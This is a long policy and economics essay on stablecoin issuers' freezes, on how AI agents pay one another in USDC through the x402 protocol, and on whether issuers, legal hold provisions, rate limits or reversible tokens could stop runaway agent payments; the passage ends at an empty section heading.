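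The figure is useful mainly to a holder who wants to know the odds of getting a freeze lifted, and it is only a rough guide, since a well-documented business presumably has better odds than average. Estimating how often freezes are wrongful would require checking the evidence behind a random sample of them, which would need the issuers' cooperation.

### Who earns the interest

Circle invests the dollars behind USDC, and its terms give holders no right to the returns. A freeze doesn't change this. Circle's access policy says the company sets aside reserves matching the frozen tokens, but doesn't promise the interest to anyone. Tether also keeps earning interest on the reserves behind frozen USDT, as Conduit and Riverstone complain.

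At an assumed 4% a year, Tether would earn about $110,000 a year on Conduit's 2.76 million USDT and about $1.8 million on Riverstone's 44.7 million. Tether would have earned the same without a freeze for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation, but the freeze prevents the holder from ending those earnings by redeeming the tokens.

Conduit wants Tether to hand over these profits in addition to the tokens, and Riverstone calls them unjust enrichment. They have a fair point, because USDT holders give up interest in return for money they can move at any time, and holders whose tokens are frozen have neither the interest nor the ability to move their money.

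Interest is a poor explanation for why Tether freezes tokens, though. Of the $1.26 billion it froze in 2025, it later destroyed about $698 million. The remaining $562 million would earn roughly $22 million a year at 4%, compared with $7 billion on all USDT in circulation. But Tether keeps earning that interest during a review, so it loses no money if the review is slow, even though the holder's losses grow each week.

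### Why an issuer may freeze too much or too little

Spark argues that strict liability under sanctions law pushes issuers to freeze addresses before investigating them. To see how strong this pressure can be, let q be the chance that an address belongs to a sanctioned party, M the cost to the issuer of failing to freeze such an address, and W the cost to the issuer of freezing an innocent holder. Freezing is cheaper for the issuer when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × W, or equivalently when q is greater than W ÷ (M + W).

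If a miss costs ten times as much as a wrongful freeze, the threshold for freezing is a one in eleven chance of guilt, or about 9%. An issuer following this rule would freeze some addresses that were ten times as likely to be innocent as guilty. The holder's own losses affect the calculation only if the holder can make the issuer pay for them. At present W, the issuer's cost of a wrongful freeze, is probably small, because few people sue and issuers' terms give issuers wide discretion, even over holders who aren't their customers. If Conduit or Riverstone won damages, W would rise, and issuers would have reason to check more carefully.

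For ordinary theft, issuers used to have more reason to wait than to freeze. An issuer faces no sanctions penalty for leaving funds unfrozen if the thief isn't under sanctions, and if it waits for a court order, it can blame the court for any mistake. In April 2026, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said the company would not freeze USDC without an order. *Circle under fire as $230M in stolen USDC flows unblocked* (Adejumo, 2026) compares the 16 business wallets with 15 thefts since 2022, worth $420 million, in which critics say Circle acted too slowly.

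Waiting has become more expensive since then. On April 14, 2026, an investor in Drift sued Circle in Massachusetts for failing to freeze the stolen funds, on behalf of more than 100 people, according to *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, a page on a Florida defense lawyer's website. Drift also said it would switch from USDC to USDT, and it secured a $147.5 million recovery package from Tether and partners. Circle thus lost business because it hadn't frozen the funds, three weeks after businesses had attacked it for an earlier freeze. Circle could owe damages for waiting if the Drift investors win. A win for Conduit would make it more expensive for Tether to act on thin evidence.

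The best argument for acting first, which also applied on the night of the Binance theft, is that an issuer can undo a freeze but not an escape. If Tether had waited for a warrant in the 2024 forfeiture case, the holder would have had 61 days to move the tokens, which a thief can do in minutes. Tether also says that its ability to trace and freeze USDT sets it apart from the traditional financial system, which it describes as mostly a "disconnected black box."

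The case for freezing first is convincing for the first hours, but it weakens as the issuer gets time to check its evidence and the police get time to go to a judge. It does not justify destroying tokens before the holder has had a hearing, because the holder may then lose the best chance of getting them back.

A fixed time limit would address this, but it could also release suspects' funds. If freezes had expired after 14 days unless a court extended them, Conduit would have had its money back in October 2025, or at least a court order to contest. The suspect in the forfeiture case would also have had his tokens back, unless prosecutors had obtained a court order much sooner than they did. A longer limit of perhaps 60 to 90 days would give investigators more time, and it could come with a duty to tell the holder which authority asked for the freeze. But a business with only eight hours'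 worth of working cash might not survive a freeze that long.

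## How AI agents pay each other, and where the issuer sits

Most payments by AI agents are below 10 cents, while the average transaction in Conduit's frozen wallet was about $250,000. Credit cards don't suit such small payments because the processing fee can exceed the price. Stablecoins can move these sums cheaply, and agents most often pay with them through x402, a protocol that makes payment part of an ordinary web request. Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). The foundation behind it launched in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

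### Buying one quote for 5 cents

x402 takes its name from a status code, 402, which means "Payment Required" and which web servers hardly ever used before. Suppose the agent from the earlier example buys a single exchange-rate quote for 0.05 USDC on Base, and the seller is another AI agent. Under the specification from x402, the purchase goes like this:

1. The buying agent asks the seller's server for the quote, much as a browser asks for a page.
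2. The server answers with code 402 and its terms, which include the price, the token, the blockchain, the address to pay and a time limit.
3. The buyer's software signs an authorization that names the payer, the payee, the amount, a time window and a random number. It then repeats the request with the authorization attached. No money has moved yet.
4. The seller passes the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks payments and submits them to the blockchain. The facilitator checks the signature, the payer's balance, the amount, the time window and the match with the seller's terms. It also simulates the transfer, which means running the token's code without recording the result.
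5. If everything passes, the facilitator submits the authorization to the USDC contract and pays the network fee. The contract moves 0.05 USDC to the seller.
6. The seller sends the quote, along with a reference to the transaction.

Kim, Britz and Knott proposed this type of authorization in *ERC-3009* (2020), also known as EIP-3009. The signature covers both the amount and the payee, so the facilitator can't change either. The random number limits each authorization to one payment.

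The arrangement is convenient, but it removes one limit on an agent stuck in a loop. An agent that pays its own fees stops when it runs out of ether, whereas an x402 agent needs no ether. The random number stops a seller from collecting twice on one authorization, but it doesn't stop the agent from signing another. Coinbase, which runs a facilitator, tells developers that when a buyer has signed twice, the usual reason is that software paid again for something it had already bought. An optional extension, which developers have to set up themselves, lets the seller recognize a repeated request and return the original answer without charging again.

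### Who could refuse the payment

Six parties could stop the 5 cents from reaching the seller.

| Party | How it could refuse | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's operator | Set a budget, withdraw the money or switch the agent off | It has to notice the problem |
| Wallet provider | Decline to sign, or ask a person to approve | It needs some control over the key |
| Seller | Turn the buyer away | It loses the sale |
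| Facilitator | Decline to check or submit the payment | The seller can use another facilitator |
| Blockchain | Leave the transaction out of every block | Nearly all block producers must refuse |
| Issuer | Freeze the payer or payee, or pause the token | It can act only on payments that reach its contract |

The operator is in the best position to prevent overspending, but the x402 specification doesn't include budgets, so each operator or wallet provider has to add its own. Asking a person to approve every purchase would work, but it defeats the purpose of having an agent make payments. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* points out that the approval can cost more than the payment.

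Facilitators have an advantage over issuers because the message they receive can include the web address and a description of the service, so a facilitator may know that the 5 cents are for a quote. Coinbase's facilitator screens the payer and the recipient against sanctions lists and other signs of risk, once when it checks the payment and again when it settles it. A refusal applies to the wallet address, though, and the buyer can pay from a different account, according to Coinbase's documentation.

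The seller can also switch to another facilitator. ERC-3009 lets anyone submit an authorization, and x402 allows sellers to run their own facilitators. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 facilitators, although the largest one on Base handled about 64% of payments there.

### Where a frozen payer fails

Suppose Circle has frozen the buying agent's address. The first three steps go ahead as usual, and in step 4 the signature, balance, amount and time window are all fine.

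A USDC payment to or from a frozen address should fail when the facilitator simulates it. The *Scheme* document, which sets the rules for fixed-price payments on Ethereum-type blockchains, tells the facilitator to simulate the same USDC function that it would call to settle, and Circle's code for that function rejects a frozen payer or payee. This is an inference from x402's rules and Circle's code, since the rules don't mention blacklists. If a careless facilitator skipped the simulation, the payment would fail at settlement, in the USDC contract itself.

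An agent whose payment fails because an address is frozen may never find out the reason. None of x402's standard error codes indicates a frozen address, and Coinbase reports a failed simulation as "invalid_payload", the code it also uses for a malformed request. The agent might well retry, but retrying costs it nothing.

A freeze can also take effect after the facilitator's check but before settlement. The USDC contract then rejects the payment, and the facilitator loses the fee. A seller that has already sent the quote goes unpaid, but the loss hardly matters at 5 cents a quote.

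For tokens without built-in authorizations, x402's *Exact* offers Permit2, a separate contract that collects the money through an allowance. USDT on Ethereum would have to use it. Simulation is recommended but not required with Permit2, so a frozen payer's payment is more likely to pass the check and then fail at settlement.

Freezing a facilitator's address would not stop USDC payments, since Circle's code doesn't check who submits an authorization.

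Circle also has to know which addresses to freeze, and the ledger contains only part of the information it needs. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the web exchange happens off the blockchain, so a settled x402 payment looks like any other USDC transfer made by authorization. Circle could still make a good guess about which transfers are x402 payments from the addresses that submitted them. In Ling and colleagues' data, known facilitators submitted 97% of authorized transfers on Base, though these carried only 6% of the value. But the submitting address wouldn't show what the buyer got or whether the buyer was an AI agent.

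### Tabs that settle later

Recording every 5-cent purchase on a blockchain is wasteful, so x402 also has a scheme called batch settlement. It works like a bar tab with a deposit, an arrangement known as a payment channel. x402 describes the steps, to which the amounts here are an invented example:

1. The buying agent deposits 20 USDC in an escrow contract.
2. With each request, it signs a voucher for the total it owes so far, first 0.05 USDC, then 0.10, then 0.15.
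3. The seller checks the voucher and answers at once, without waiting for the blockchain.
4. From time to time, the seller claims the money by submitting the latest vouchers from many buyers in one transaction.

After buying 300 quotes, the agent owes 15 USDC. Circle's contract has recorded the deposit and perhaps one combined claim, but none of the individual purchases. The scheme's stated purpose in x402 is to separate the promise to pay from the transfer in this way.

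Escrow also weakens a freeze on the agent's address, because the 20 USDC have already left it. The freeze stops only further deposits, and the seller can presumably still collect. To block the payment, Circle would have to freeze the seller's address or the escrow contract, and freezing the contract would also lock any other buyers' deposits there.

The deposit does limit the damage, though. An agent stuck in a loop that buys ten quotes a second would use up 20 USDC in 40 seconds and then stop, unless its software refills the deposit automatically. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a rival system from Stripe and Tempo, has a similar feature. Dune describes sessions in which an agent authorizes a spending limit in advance and then makes many tiny payments without a blockchain transaction for each.

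### When Circle runs more than the token

Circle has its own batching system, Gateway, which gives the issuer a much closer view of the payments. An agent deposits USDC in Gateway once and signs an authorization for each purchase. According to Circle, the seller or its facilitator sends every authorization to Gateway, which checks it and later settles the net amounts in bulk. If one agent buys $3.00 of quotes from another and sells it $2.90 of translations, only the 10-cent difference has to move on the blockchain.

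Sharing the fee among thousands of payments makes very small ones affordable. Circle lists a minimum of $0.000001 per payment in a batch, compared with about a cent or more for payments that settle individually.

Outsiders can learn even less from the ledger than with ordinary x402, but Circle's system handles each authorization before settlement. Circle says this happens in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor meant to prevent tampering with the software inside. Circle can't forge or start a payment, because each one needs the agent's signature, but it could presumably decline to process one. It might have to do so in Gateway itself, because freezing the agent's address wouldn't automatically freeze money deposited there, just as with escrow. Circle may have closed this gap by making Gateway apply its blacklist.

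Circle's *Agent nanopayments* combines Gateway with wallets for agents and a marketplace where agents can find services. Circle has also developed a blockchain, Arc, and a Circle sample application settles payments on Arc's test network. An agent that used the whole range would get its wallet, payment processing, blockchain and money from the same company. Circle could then refuse a payment at several points, some well before it would need to freeze funds. But this applies only to agents and sellers that choose Circle's services, and anyone can use USDC without them.

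### Payments with no token issuer

Agents can also pay by card. Neither Circle nor Tether is involved in these payments, but the issuing bank and the card network can refuse them. Dune reports that Visa has written a card version of MPP and is testing a tool that lets AI agents make card payments from a command line.

Two other systems are mainly for shopping on a person's behalf. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for TRM Labs, describes Google's AP2 as a way to verify that a user authorized an agent's purchases. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, connects AI assistants to merchants so users can buy things during a conversation. In both, a person approves the purchase at some point, so most of these payments are not strictly agent-to-agent.

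MPP can also run over Lightning, a network for fast bitcoin payments, through an extension from the company Lightspark. No bank or token issuer is then available to stop a payment. Even the x402 specification lets a seller name an ordinary currency instead of a token, and its naming system for networks extends to American and European bank transfers.

These alternatives were tiny at first. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts MPP's volume in the first few weeks after its March 2026 launch at about $25,000 across roughly 115,000 transactions, an average of about 22 cents each.

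### How much money agents move

Nearly all the money that moves through x402 is USDC, which Circle issues. Hodge found that USDC made up 99.6% of the value settled on Base, Solana and Polygon between May 2025 and September 2026. OpenZeppelin (2026) cites an earlier figure of 98.6% from the crypto firm Keyrock. Circle is therefore the issuer that matters for these payments, at least on those blockchains. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reports heavy x402 traffic in one month on the XRP Ledger, which Hodge's count leaves out.

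Estimates of the total vary widely. The lowest in the table comes from *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which covers only Base and matches each payment to a transfer with the same payer, recipient and amount. The last column is the value divided by the number of payments.

| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyrock, cited by OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | $0.41 |
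| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.32 |
| Hodge | Three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.26 |
| Visa, adjusted volume | Since May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | $0.14 |
| *The Web4 Agent Economy* | Base | 11.6 million | $0.64 million | $0.05 |

Hodge's count runs five months longer than Keyrock's but is $20 million lower. A running total can't fall, so the totals can't all measure the same thing. The averages also overstate the typical payment. Chainalysis, in an October 2026 report summarized by Grigera Naón, found that more than 87% of over 138 million payments on Base were for less than 10 cents, so a small share of larger payments must raise the average.

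According to CryptoSlate, the data company Artemis counted 2.89 million x402 payments in one month, averaging $0.52 each and totaling about $1.5 million. Volume had by then fallen 77% from its peak. Blockport's *AI Agent Payments Far Smaller Than Reported; Rails Gain Momentum* cites a similar estimate from Noah Levine of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who found $1.6 million over 30 days after removing wash trades (payments people make to themselves to fake activity). An earlier claim had put the figure at $24 million.

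These amounts are very small by stablecoin standards. At the pace of their first swap, the Binance attackers would have moved Hodge's sixteen-month total in less than four minutes.

The agents' speed matters more to an issuer than their spending. In late 2025, the median wallet in Chainalysis's data made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, the gap had fallen to 18 minutes. That is shorter than the 23 minutes Tether took to respond to the Binance theft, so an agent with a new address could often start spending before an issuer had dealt with a report about its old one.

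### Payments that go around in circles

Much of this traffic may not be commerce. Faking a purchase costs almost nothing, because the facilitator pays the fees and the buyer can get the money straight back. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments in their study totaled about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

To separate real demand from the rest, they traced where each payer's money came from and where the seller's receipts went. They then sorted the payments into three groups:

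- In 21.2% of payments, the payer and payee were the same address, or the money never left a closed group of addresses. The researchers call these fictitious. They made up 54% of the value.
- Another 63.8% stayed within a group of linked addresses that was not completely closed.
- The remaining 15.0% went to someone outside any group the researchers could identify.

One operator in the second group, lnpay, spread money over 337 wallets in amounts of 40 or 50 USDC. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of what it received back to the original funder. That looks like manufactured traffic, but Ling and colleagues do not call the whole group fake, because a company that holds wallets for many customers' agents would also fund them from one account, and some of its internal payments could reflect real purchases.

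They conclude that genuine independent demand was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only what demonstrably reached a service in x402's public catalog, and the upper one counts everything they could not prove fictitious. Data on sellers gives some support to the lower figure. The catalog had 25,163 offers on Base, but they came from only 811 distinct addresses, of which just 249 had ever earned at least $10.

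Hodge tried to estimate how much of the genuine-looking commerce came from agents. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Hodge attributed 7.5% of that (about $1.9 million) to agents under a permissive test and 0.6% (about $154,000) under a strict one. The strict test counts an address only if its payments vary over months and it either appears in a public registry of agents or buys from more than one seller. Hodge admits that this test may miss agents that do one job and always pay the same price.

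The traffic is also concentrated. In late October 2026, ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a small tracking project, attributed 87% of the agent payments it had recorded to 446 addresses. Circle could freeze that many addresses in an afternoon, but if Ling and colleagues are right, the freeze would mostly interrupt operators who were paying themselves.

### Recorded failures

The accounting agent's loop ran up $50,000 in charges on a cloud account, and the OpenAI model spent nearly worthless tokens, so neither case involved two agents paying each other real money.

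In the largest burst of automated payments in Ling and colleagues' study, three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, apparently deliberately. All three stopped within the same two seconds on November 28, most likely because whoever ran them switched them off. The money never left the wallets, but the episode shows that a few programs can make tens of millions of payments.

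Deception is harder to find in the data, because a payment to a dishonest seller carries the same valid signature as any other. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) examines almost 120 million transactions on Base and Solana for patterns consistent with attacks on x402, but explicitly does not treat any of them as confirmed attacks.

There seems to be no public record of large runaway spending between agents on a blockchain, but this is only mildly reassuring because the counts above would probably miss it. An agent that keeps buying the same quote pays one seller a fixed price each time, so Hodge's test would classify it as an ordinary script. If its payments made up most of the seller's income, the screen for bulk flows would remove them. The raw totals rule out a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars through x402, but not a loss of $50,000, which is more than four months of agent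 spending by Hodge's strict test.

Owners also have little reason to publish such losses. A facilitator might notice first, since it pays the fee on every transaction. The looping agent's 36,000 payments an hour would cost its facilitator about $94 an hour, at roughly a quarter of a cent each. With batch settlement, the facilitator would mostly lose that warning, because the agent could spend its whole deposit before anyone submitted a claim.

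## Could an issuer stop runaway agent payments?

Unlike a facilitator, Circle pays no fee on ordinary USDC payments, so it would probably hear about runaway payments from somebody else. It could still stop them if seven premises hold:

1. The agents pay in tokens that an issuer can freeze.
2. The issuer can tell runaway payments from ordinary ones.
3. It can find the addresses involved.
4. It can act before most of the harm is done.
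5. It has the legal power to act and a reason to use it.
6. The agents then stop, instead of carrying on in another token.
7. The stop does less damage than the runaway would have done.

An argument that depends on seven premises can be weak even if each one is plausible. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven were true would be only 48%. This figure is an illustration, because the premises aren't independent, since an issuer that can't recognize a runaway agent will also be slow to act.

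### Agents mostly pay in USDC

The premise about freezable tokens is the best supported, because nearly all x402 payments are in USDC. The main objection is that USDC is only a default, which developers could change with a software update. Some agents can already pay by card or in bitcoin. The premise holds for most of today's traffic but may not hold in two years.

### A runaway looks like ordinary traffic

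The ledger shows who paid whom, how much and when, but not whether the buyer wanted the goods. Suppose a million wallets are active and 100 of them are out of control. An alarm that catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 10,098 wallets, and 9,999 of them would be doing nothing wrong. Ordinary agent traffic can also look strange, for instance when a company funds many customers' wallets from one account.

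But others can help the issuer spot the problem. The owner knows what the agent was supposed to buy, the seller can see the same request arriving thousands of times, and the facilitator often has a description of the purchase. Any one of them would be enough if they could reach the issuer quickly and be believed. Taylor Monahan could do that on the night of the Binance theft because people in the industry know her, but a small company with a broken agent would probably end up in a support queue.

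### Finding the addresses, and finding them again

New addresses are free to create, and software that links them to one operator makes mistakes. The U.S. Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026), a report to Congress, warns that tracing money across blockchains requires complex rules of thumb and is likely to reduce confidence in the result. Analytics companies keep many of these rules secret, so some banks compare results from several tools. Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, told Congress in *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System* (2026) that tracing flows is no substitute for knowing who the customers are.

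A faulty agent is easier to find than a thief because it isn't hiding. It normally keeps using the same address, and its money comes from an owner who may have funded many other wallets from the same account. An issuer can therefore probably find an agent that is overspending by accident. This is much less certain if the agent changes addresses often, which some will do for harmless reasons, such as keeping each customer's spending separate.

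### A late freeze can still catch the money

Tether took 56 minutes to act after the first Binance withdrawal, with billions of dollars at stake and the US government asking for help. An issuer seems unlikely to move that fast for a wallet holding a few thousand dollars.

But a freeze can be useful after the payments have gone through. If the seller still has the money, Circle can freeze it and give the buyer time to go to court. This works best against a dishonest seller, because an honest one has already delivered what the agent ordered, and freezing its money would move the loss from the buyer to the seller.

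### A lawful malfunction gives the issuer little reason to act

Tether's terms might allow a freeze for a malfunction alone, but Circle's policy doesn't cover malfunctions, and no law generally requires a freeze for one. Circle also wants agents to use USDC. A record of freezing their wallets would hurt that business, though ignoring owners' requests for help could also hurt it.

A wallet provider could solve much of this by asking owners, when they first put money in an agent's wallet, to agree to a short hold if they or a person they name requests one. Circle would then be carrying out the owner's instructions instead of judging somebody else's payments. Consent wouldn't help if the owner were happy with what the agent was doing but it was harming other people.

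### Agents switch tokens without trying to evade anything

An x402 seller can list several ways to pay, each with its own token and blockchain. Suppose a seller accepts USDC on Base, USDC on Solana and another company's dollar token, and the buying agent holds some of each. If Circle freezes the agent's address on Base, the agent could still pay with USDC on Solana or with the other company's token.

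1. The agent tries to pay in USDC on Base, the first option on the list. The payment fails, and the error code doesn't mention a freeze.
2. Its software tries again and then marks that option as unavailable.
3. It moves on to USDC on Solana, where it has a different address that Circle hasn't frozen.
4. If that fails too, it pays with the other company's token.

All this might take a few seconds. The programmer wrote the fallback for network outages, much as a shopper carries a second card in case the first fails. The agent is not trying to evade the freeze and may have no way to detect it.

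The freeze still has some effect, because the agent can't move its USDC on Base and can spend only what it holds elsewhere. Most agents seem to hold little besides USDC today, so many would stop fairly soon. That could change after the first well-publicized freeze, which would give any developer who wants a reliable agent a reason to add a second token.

A partial remedy would be easy to implement. x402 could add an error code for a frozen address, and wallet software could respond to it by stopping all spending and alerting the owner. This would work only for owners who want their agents to stop, but that includes nearly everyone whose agent has broken down.

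### A stop can cost more than the runaway

A freeze could do more or less harm than the runaway payments, depending on how long it lasts and who else has money at the address. Losing access to one agent's wallet for twenty minutes would do little harm. But some disputed freezes have lasted more than a year, and freezing a shared pool or an escrow contract would lock out its other users.

An issuer could limit the damage by freezing only the address that is losing money and unfreezing it as soon as someone fixes the fault, but this would require staff around the clock. It could instead use a global pause, which needs no list of addresses but affects every holder. The less harmful option depends on the kind of runaway.

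### One faulty agent and one wallet

The agent from the earlier example has 5,000 USDC and wastes 1,800 an hour on quotes it can't read. If Circle acted 23 minutes after an alert, as Tether did in October 2026, the agent would spend another 690 USDC before the freeze. The owner would most likely be the one sending the alert, and could instead move the remaining money to a new address within seconds and keep using it. After a freeze, the owner would have to wait for Circle to release the money.

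A freeze makes more sense if the owner has lost the private key, or if an intruder has taken over the agent and could move the balance before the owner does. Even then, the owner has to convince Circle that the wallet is theirs.

Sometimes the money is gone before anyone can act. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes a server that charges more than the agent's operator meant to allow, either because of a wrong setting or as an attack. An agent with no spending limit pays the full amount. If the price is 5,000 USDC, a single payment empties the wallet, and Circle can only try to freeze the money at the seller's address.

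A global pause would also stop this agent, but it would halt everyone else's USDC on that blockchain to save at most $5,000.

### Ten thousand wallets at $1,000 a second

If 10,000 wallets each made ten one-cent payments a second, perhaps because they all ran the same faulty update, together they would move $1,000 a second. They would move about $2.2 million in 37 minutes or $3.4 million in 56 minutes, the two delays measured for Tether in the Binance theft.

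This would far exceed the usual volume of agent payments. *A402* (2026) reports that x402 handled more than 100 million payments worth $24 million in its first seven months. The 10,000 wallets would make that many payments in 17 minutes and move that much money in under seven hours.

The wallets couldn't make 100,000 payments a second as individual transfers, because that is far more than the networks carry. The U.S. Treasury report cites 3.8 billion successful transactions a month across nine blockchains in early 2025, which is about 1,500 a second. The wallets would have to use vouchers or some other form of batching. If each wallet put 20 USDC in escrow at a time, each deposit would last 200 seconds, and Circle's contract would record about 50 new deposits a second instead of 100,000 payments.

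Circle could respond in several ways. The table assumes that it starts after 56 minutes and that no wallet runs out of money first.

| Circle's response | Total moved by the time the payments stop |
|---|---|
| Pause USDC on the blockchain | $3.4 million |
| Freeze 20 sellers that receive all the payments | $3.4 million |
| Freeze ten wallets a second | $3.9 million |
| Freeze one wallet a second | $8.4 million |

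The agents could use vouchers to commit up to $200,000 more from deposits already in escrow. A pause wouldn't cancel those vouchers, and the sellers could collect on them once Circle lifted the pause.

Freezing the sellers is the best choice if there are only a few of them, although their other customers also couldn't pay them in USDC. If the 10,000 wallets are paying thousands of different sellers, Circle has to choose between a long list of freezes and a pause.

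Suppose other people send $1 billion an hour in USDC on the same blockchain. A one-hour pause would prevent $3.6 million of runaway payments. It would do more harm than good if the delay cost everyone else more than 0.36% of the value they were sending. Many payments can wait an hour at no cost, but a borrower who has to repay a USDC loan before the lending protocol sells the collateral may lose much more than that.

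The $3.6 million also overstates the harm in some cases. If the wallets pay each other in a circle, each one gets back roughly what it spends, and the owners lose mainly fees and the cost of any services the agents use. If the money goes to outside sellers, each wallet needs $336 to keep going for 56 minutes. Many wallets built for one-cent purchases probably hold less than that and would run out of money before Circle acted.

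### A price spiral with no address at fault

In the last case, a hundred agents bid for computing time on an online marketplace. Each owner has told their agent to raise its bid by 2% whenever another agent outbids it. With one round of bidding per second, the price doubles in 35 seconds and is almost eleven times as high after two minutes. Every agent is following lawful instructions and has the money to pay.

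If Circle froze the highest bidder's address, the next bidder would get the computing time at a price 2% lower. If it froze the marketplace's address, nobody could buy, including customers who had agreed on a price last week. Circle would have no wrongdoer to identify in either case.

A global pause is even less suitable, because it would stop the payments but not the bidding. Bids are messages on the marketplace's servers, so the agents could keep outbidding each other during the pause and face a higher price when it ended. The pause would also prevent people with no connection to the marketplace from paying their suppliers. Agents with a second token could keep buying, which would give them an arbitrary advantage over other bidders.

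The marketplace could deal with the spiral much better by halting the auction or limiting how much a price can rise in a minute. Stock exchanges similarly pause trading in one company's shares without interfering with the banking system.

### Temporary holds and a stalled safe harbor

An issuer can already turn a freeze into a temporary hold by lifting it after an hour. But it lacks clear legal protection if it acts on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. In March 2026, the U.S. Treasury recommended that Congress pass a "hold law" to protect institutions that voluntarily hold digital assets during a short investigation of suspected crime. It added that Congress should consider transparency and consumer protection when writing such a law.

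The CLARITY Act, a bill on crypto markets that the House has passed, includes a provision of this kind. Croke Fairchild's *CLARITY* (2026), an analysis from a law firm, sets out how it would work:

1. The issuer reasonably believes that a transaction is connected to a violation of state or federal law, or it receives a written request from a law enforcement agency that names a specific wallet, address, account or transaction.
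2. It may then delay the transaction for up to 30 days.
3. It tries to notify the customer, unless that would get in the way of an investigation. If the hold was its own idea, it also notifies law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission.
4. An agency can extend the hold to a total of 180 days with a written request.
5. The issuer keeps records for three years. In return, the customer can't sue it over a hold made in good faith, even if the suspicion was mistaken.

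A summary from Senator Lummis's office, which numbers the provision section 10305, describes it as clarifying that issuers may place such holds. The bill stalled after its supporters lost a vote on September 15, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026).

The provision's main weakness for runaway payments is that it covers suspected crimes, not accidents. It would protect Circle if an intruder had taken over an agent. It wouldn't clearly protect Circle for the agent that can't read its quotes, and it wouldn't apply to the bidding war at all. Holds would also be optional, so an issuer could still do nothing.

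The token contracts are also poorly suited to the bill, which refers to delaying a transaction. Neither Tether nor Circle has a function that delays a single transfer. They would have to freeze the whole address and lift the freeze later, so one suspicious payment to a shop could lock up all of the shop's USDC.

Immunity from lawsuits would also encourage more freezes. In the earlier example, freezing was worthwhile for an issuer at a one in eleven chance of guilt. If immunity cut the cost of a wrongful freeze to a tenth, that threshold would fall to about one in a hundred. Requiring the issuer to have a reasonable belief should rule out freezes on such weak evidence, but a holder who can't sue has no easy way to test what the issuer believed. Croke Fairchild notes that an agency's request would need only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than a judge applies to a warrant. The firm regards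 the time limits and records as meaningful safeguards, though a 30-day freeze could still ruin a small business.

### Speed limits in the token contract

A speed limit would restrict how fast tokens can leave an address, without anyone having to detect a fault. In the simplest version, each address may send B dollars at once, and its allowance then refills at r dollars an hour. In t hours, it can send at most B + r × t dollars. With B at $20 and r at $20 an hour, each of the 10,000 wallets could send at most $38.67 in 56 minutes, compared with $336 without the limit.

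Circle's contract already limits how many tokens each minting address can create, but ordinary transfers are harder to limit. An exchange or a lending pool needs to send millions of dollars an hour, so somebody would have to decide which addresses to exempt. The contract would also have to record recent spending for every address, which would make each transfer more expensive. And an operator could get around the limit by splitting its money across several addresses, which are free to create. An agent would need nine to spend $336 in 56 minutes.

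The limit would work quite well against faulty agents, which wouldn't normally open eight more addresses by accident, but badly against anyone who had planned for it.

### Transfers that judges can reverse

Issuers have also considered making payments reversible. Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, told the Financial Times in September 2025 that a way to refund payments after fraud or a dispute would help stablecoins become mainstream, according to PYMNTS's *Circle Exploring Refunds in Cases of Fraud or Disputes*. Protos' *Circle rarely freezes stolen funds but wants reversible transactions* quotes him on the "inherent tension" between moving money immediately and making the transfer irrevocable. A year later, Tarbert told Congress that technical finality is not the same as legal finality. A court can decide that money belongs to someone else even after the payment has settled on the ledger.

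The most detailed design is older than these remarks. Wang, Wang and Boneh (2022), in *ERC-20R and ERC-721R*, a proposal from Stanford, described a token whose transfers can be undone for about four days:

1. The victim sends a freeze request with evidence and puts up a stake, which they lose if the judges reject the request.
2. A randomly chosen panel, perhaps twelve judges from a large pool, decides within a day or two whether to freeze the money. Their pay doesn't depend on how they vote.
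3. The contract follows the money from address to address and freezes the disputed amount wherever it is now.
4. After a trial that may take weeks or months, the judges either return the money or release it.

Tether's freeze always locks an address's whole balance and covers one address at a time. The tracing would solve both problems. Suppose a thief takes 100 tokens, keeps 50 and sends 25 to each of two other addresses. The contract would freeze 50, 25 and 25, and leave any other money at those addresses alone. It would do this in one transaction, so nobody could move tokens during the freeze.

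A thief would also find it harder to swap reversible tokens for ether. Ether sellers wouldn't want tokens that judges might take back, so the thief would have to wait four days or accept a much worse price. Two reversible tokens can be traded for each other immediately, because if judges undo one side of the trade, the party who loses out can ask them to undo the other side. Wang and colleagues expect this to create pressure to make other tokens reversible too.

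The design suits a large theft better than a stream of tiny payments. Each freeze request concerns one transaction, and only someone directly affected can make it. The 10,000 wallets would make 336 million payments in 56 minutes, none of them large enough to justify a stake or a judge's time. Batching many purchases into one claim would help. But a seller can't take back a quote it has already sent, so sellers of data might insist on tokens that are past the four-day window. Agents would then have to wait before spending new earnings with those sellers.

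### Limits closer to the agent

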